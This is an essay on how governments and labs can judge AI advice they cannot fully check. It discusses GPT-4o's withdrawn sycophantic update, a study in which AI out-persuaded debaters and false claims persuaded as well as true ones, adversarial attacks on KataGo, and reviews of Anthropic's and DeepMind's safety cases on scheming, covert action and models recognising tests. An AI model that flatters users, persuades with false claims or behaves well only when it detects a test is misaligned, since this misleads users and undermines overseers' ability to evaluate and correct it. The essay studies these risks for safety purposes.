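In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and thought this had weakened its protection against flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because the users who tried it liked it. The experts were right, but they had only an impression, while OpenAI had favourable figures from many users.

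The problem may reinforce itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve when they have to approve one step after another. If developers then train new systems on those approvals, the systems learn from the overseers' inattention as well as their judgment.

One remedy is to keep some checks out of the training. A developer could train a model on one group of specialists' ratings and test it against experiments the model has never seen. This is possible for a claim about today's AI models, but not for a pension plan whose results are not yet known.

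### AI that out-argues debate champions

An AI can be persuasive without training on a reviewer's ratings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses. Each persuader then had a text conversation about a British policy question with a member of the public, who rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

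Talking to a debater moved people 8.3 points further towards the policy than a chat about something unrelated. Talking to the AI moved them 4.6 points more than talking to a debater did. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, the AI still beat them by about 4 points. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of their study payment to charity.

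The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

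In this study, the AI competed with debaters to persuade ordinary survey participants, so the study doesn't show that an AI could talk a pensions economist into a bad pension plan. A specialist would recognise more of the false claims. Still, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). None of them had a specialist's knowledge, so it is hard to say how large the lead would be among specialists.

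The results suggest that a panel could require a short written case from the AI and check each claim before discussing the conclusion. It could also wait before deciding. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people can forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so a delay weakens persuasion without showing whether the advice was right.

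### What a track record leaves untested

A government that ignores an AI's arguments and looks only at its record could miss weaknesses, even if the record is excellent. KataGo, the Go program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professionals' moves, plays far better than any human under normal conditions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. They report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

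The attacking program was bad at Go, and ordinary amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not treat the ring as in danger until it was too late to save it. The method was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The method also worked against other leading programs.

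Professionals had been studying superhuman programs for about five years by then. They had not exposed the weakness because strong players rarely create such positions, so millions of normal games contained little evidence of it. KataGo's record was accurate for opponents trying to play good Go, but not for one looking for a way to make it fail.

The weakness was also hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already trained it on hand-constructed positions illustrating the trap. The researchers also tried repeatedly attacking the program and retraining it against each new attack, and using a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trap. Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice,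 so it should be one of the easier places to fix such a problem.

An AI's good record of advising people who wanted its advice to work is weak evidence that its advice will work when others try to get around it. Employers and financial firms will look for loopholes in a pension plan, and they may find one that never came up in the AI's earlier work. An AI that designs safety measures for other AIs faces a similar risk, because those AIs could learn to get around the measures.

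Specialists can help here without following the AI's reasoning. Pelrine needed to know only how to produce a ring that KataGo would misjudge, not why it misjudged it. A tax lawyer could similarly search an AI's plan for loopholes, but might miss one, just as the professionals who studied Go programs missed that weakness.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Nobody can wait for the outcome before judging the risk that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed whether the company's models might cause one because of misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It rated the risk as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

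METR, an organisation that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

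The reviewers thought the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They were therefore much surer of the conclusion than of the argument for it, and their reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve. Similarly, a doctor who knows nothing about a toddler's character can be confident that the toddler won't drive the family car, but that confidence has to end as the child grows up.

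Anthropic listed several ways its assessment could be wrong. The models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believed, their abilities might change suddenly as they grew, and they might recognise tests more often than expected. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will add little evidence. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which has the same drawback because Claude is the model being assessed.

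We cannot yet tell from experience how likely a catastrophe is. A year without one would be 99% likely if the annual risk were 1%, and 90% likely if it were 10%. Such a year therefore favours the lower figure by odds of only 1.1 to 1.

METR's review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or remove parts of it, but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Readers who cannot see the internal report still have to trust the reviewers about what it contained.

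Two of METR's other reviews concerned a different danger, that AI might speed up progress in risky ways by automating research and development. In May METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". The reviewers would probably have rejected the conclusion if they had relied on the report alone. They accepted it because of other evidence, including their own tests of the model.

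By November the evidence was less clear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had far more access to the company's data, which gave them better evidence. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so the public had to take more of the reviewers' judgment on trust. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

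Outside experts can also test the premises of a safety argument without much access to the AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind had reasoned that a model could do such harm only if it were as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else.

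In response, the reviewers cited two accidents that required no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the company over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. The reviewers could see that this premise needed better support without understanding Gemini. But their objection shows only that DeepMind's argument was incomplete, and the model may still have been safe.

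### Waiting for understanding

When nobody can follow or check a piece of advice, one response is to wait until somebody understands it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a version of this for AI companies. Independent auditors would select a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it and any release that depended on it until they could. Repeated failures could force the company to withdraw earlier releases.

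The proposal would require staff to know thoroughly how their software was designed and what it does, but not to explain why an AI model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally knows. This makes the rule practical, but it also means a team could pass an audit while relying on an AI whose reasoning nobody understood.

A stricter rule would delay beneficial actions for longer. Doctors who refused to prescribe aspirin until someone had explained how it works would have withheld it for most of a century. The value of waiting depends largely on whether the extra study would reveal a mistake.

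Suppose an AI recommends releasing mosquitoes and is 95% likely to be right. The release will save 1,000 lives if the AI is right and kill 9,000 people if it is wrong. Specialists could study the plan for a year first and would always approve a good one, but the delay would reduce the lives saved from 1,000 to 800.

| Choice | Average number of lives saved |
|---|---|
| Refuse the advice | 0 |
| Release the mosquitoes now | 500 |
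| Study first, if study would catch every mistake | 760 |
| Study first, if study would catch half of all mistakes | 535 |
| Study first, if study would catch no mistakes | 310 |

Waiting is clearly best if the specialists would catch every mistake, but only slightly better than acting at once if they would catch half. If they cannot follow the plan well enough to find any mistake, the year's delay leads to deaths and provides only reassurance.

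Refusing outright is the worst choice in this example, but it may not look that way to the people who make it. Everyone will know if they go ahead and the plan fails, but nobody will be able to identify the people who would have been saved by a good plan they refused.

The example depends heavily on the 95% figure. On average, an immediate release would save no lives at 90% and would increase deaths below that. Nobody could measure the difference between 90% and 95% for an untried action. Averages also treat all losses as replaceable, and a cautious government might reasonably give extra weight to harm it could never undo.

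### Acting only on what people can test or reverse

A plan can often be carried out in stages. A government could apply a pension reform to new workers first and review it every five years. Scientists could begin with mosquitoes whose genetic change dies out after a few generations. Each stage would let people check the outcome before starting the next, and would limit the damage if the AI was wrong. Where this is possible, it is usually better than waiting for an explanation, because it can reveal mistakes that specialists would not have found by reading it.

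Park suggests another way to make part of the advice testable. An AI giving advice with serious consequences would have to state the claims the decision depends on in a form a computer can check. For example, it might prove that a pension fund will stay solvent if birth rates and investment returns remain within certain limits. Economists could then concentrate on whether those limits were realistic, without needing to follow the proof.

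Park acknowledges that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer the wrong question. Even in mathematics, a proof can depend heavily on assumptions. One team that formalised the disproof of Erdős's conjecture had to assume two deep theorems without proving them in Lean. Mathematicians had good reason to accept those theorems, but the assumptions in a pension plan would be forecasts.

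Testing has drawbacks too. Some reforms work only if everyone joins at once. A trial on new workers will not show how people near retirement would react, and a small test may miss effects that appear only at a large scale. In AI safety research, a method that works on today's models may fail on a model that can recognise the test.

An action can also be reversible in principle but not in practice. Knight Capital could turn off its software, but by then it had already lost the money. A plan to reverse an action is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is not guaranteed. According to the ai.rud.is post, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, which is an automatic filter.

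A government that follows only advice it can test or reverse will reject some good advice. This may be acceptable for an optional reform, but it is harder to justify in an emergency, when doing nothing is also irreversible.

### Accepting advice because of a record elsewhere

The remaining possibility is to follow the AI because it has been right about other things. Anthropic's risk report uses similar evidence when it cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think hidden misalignment is unlikely. This evidence has some value because the new models have much in common with the old ones. It is weakest for the dangers that most need ruling out, those that appear only when models become more capable.

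How much an AI's success in one field shows about its ability in another depends on why it succeeded. An AI can become good at proving theorems because a proof checker detects its mistakes immediately, but it gets no comparable feedback on pension plans. A record of accurate economic forecasts one or two years ahead would be more relevant, although a 40-year plan might still fail for reasons that don't affect short forecasts.

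However, the government's other advisers have the same problem, since no economist has seen how a dozen of their own 40-year plans turned out. Rejecting the AI's plan usually means adopting a human one, so the fair comparison is between two sources that are both untested on the question. If the AI has done better than the economists on the most similar questions with known answers, that is a reason to prefer its plan, even if not a strong one.

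Human advisers still have one advantage in that there are many of them and they disagree. If 40 governments each follow their own economists, they will probably make different mistakes, and each can learn from the others. If all 40 follow the same AI, a flaw in its reasoning could affect every country at once, and no country would have tried a different policy that the others could learn from.
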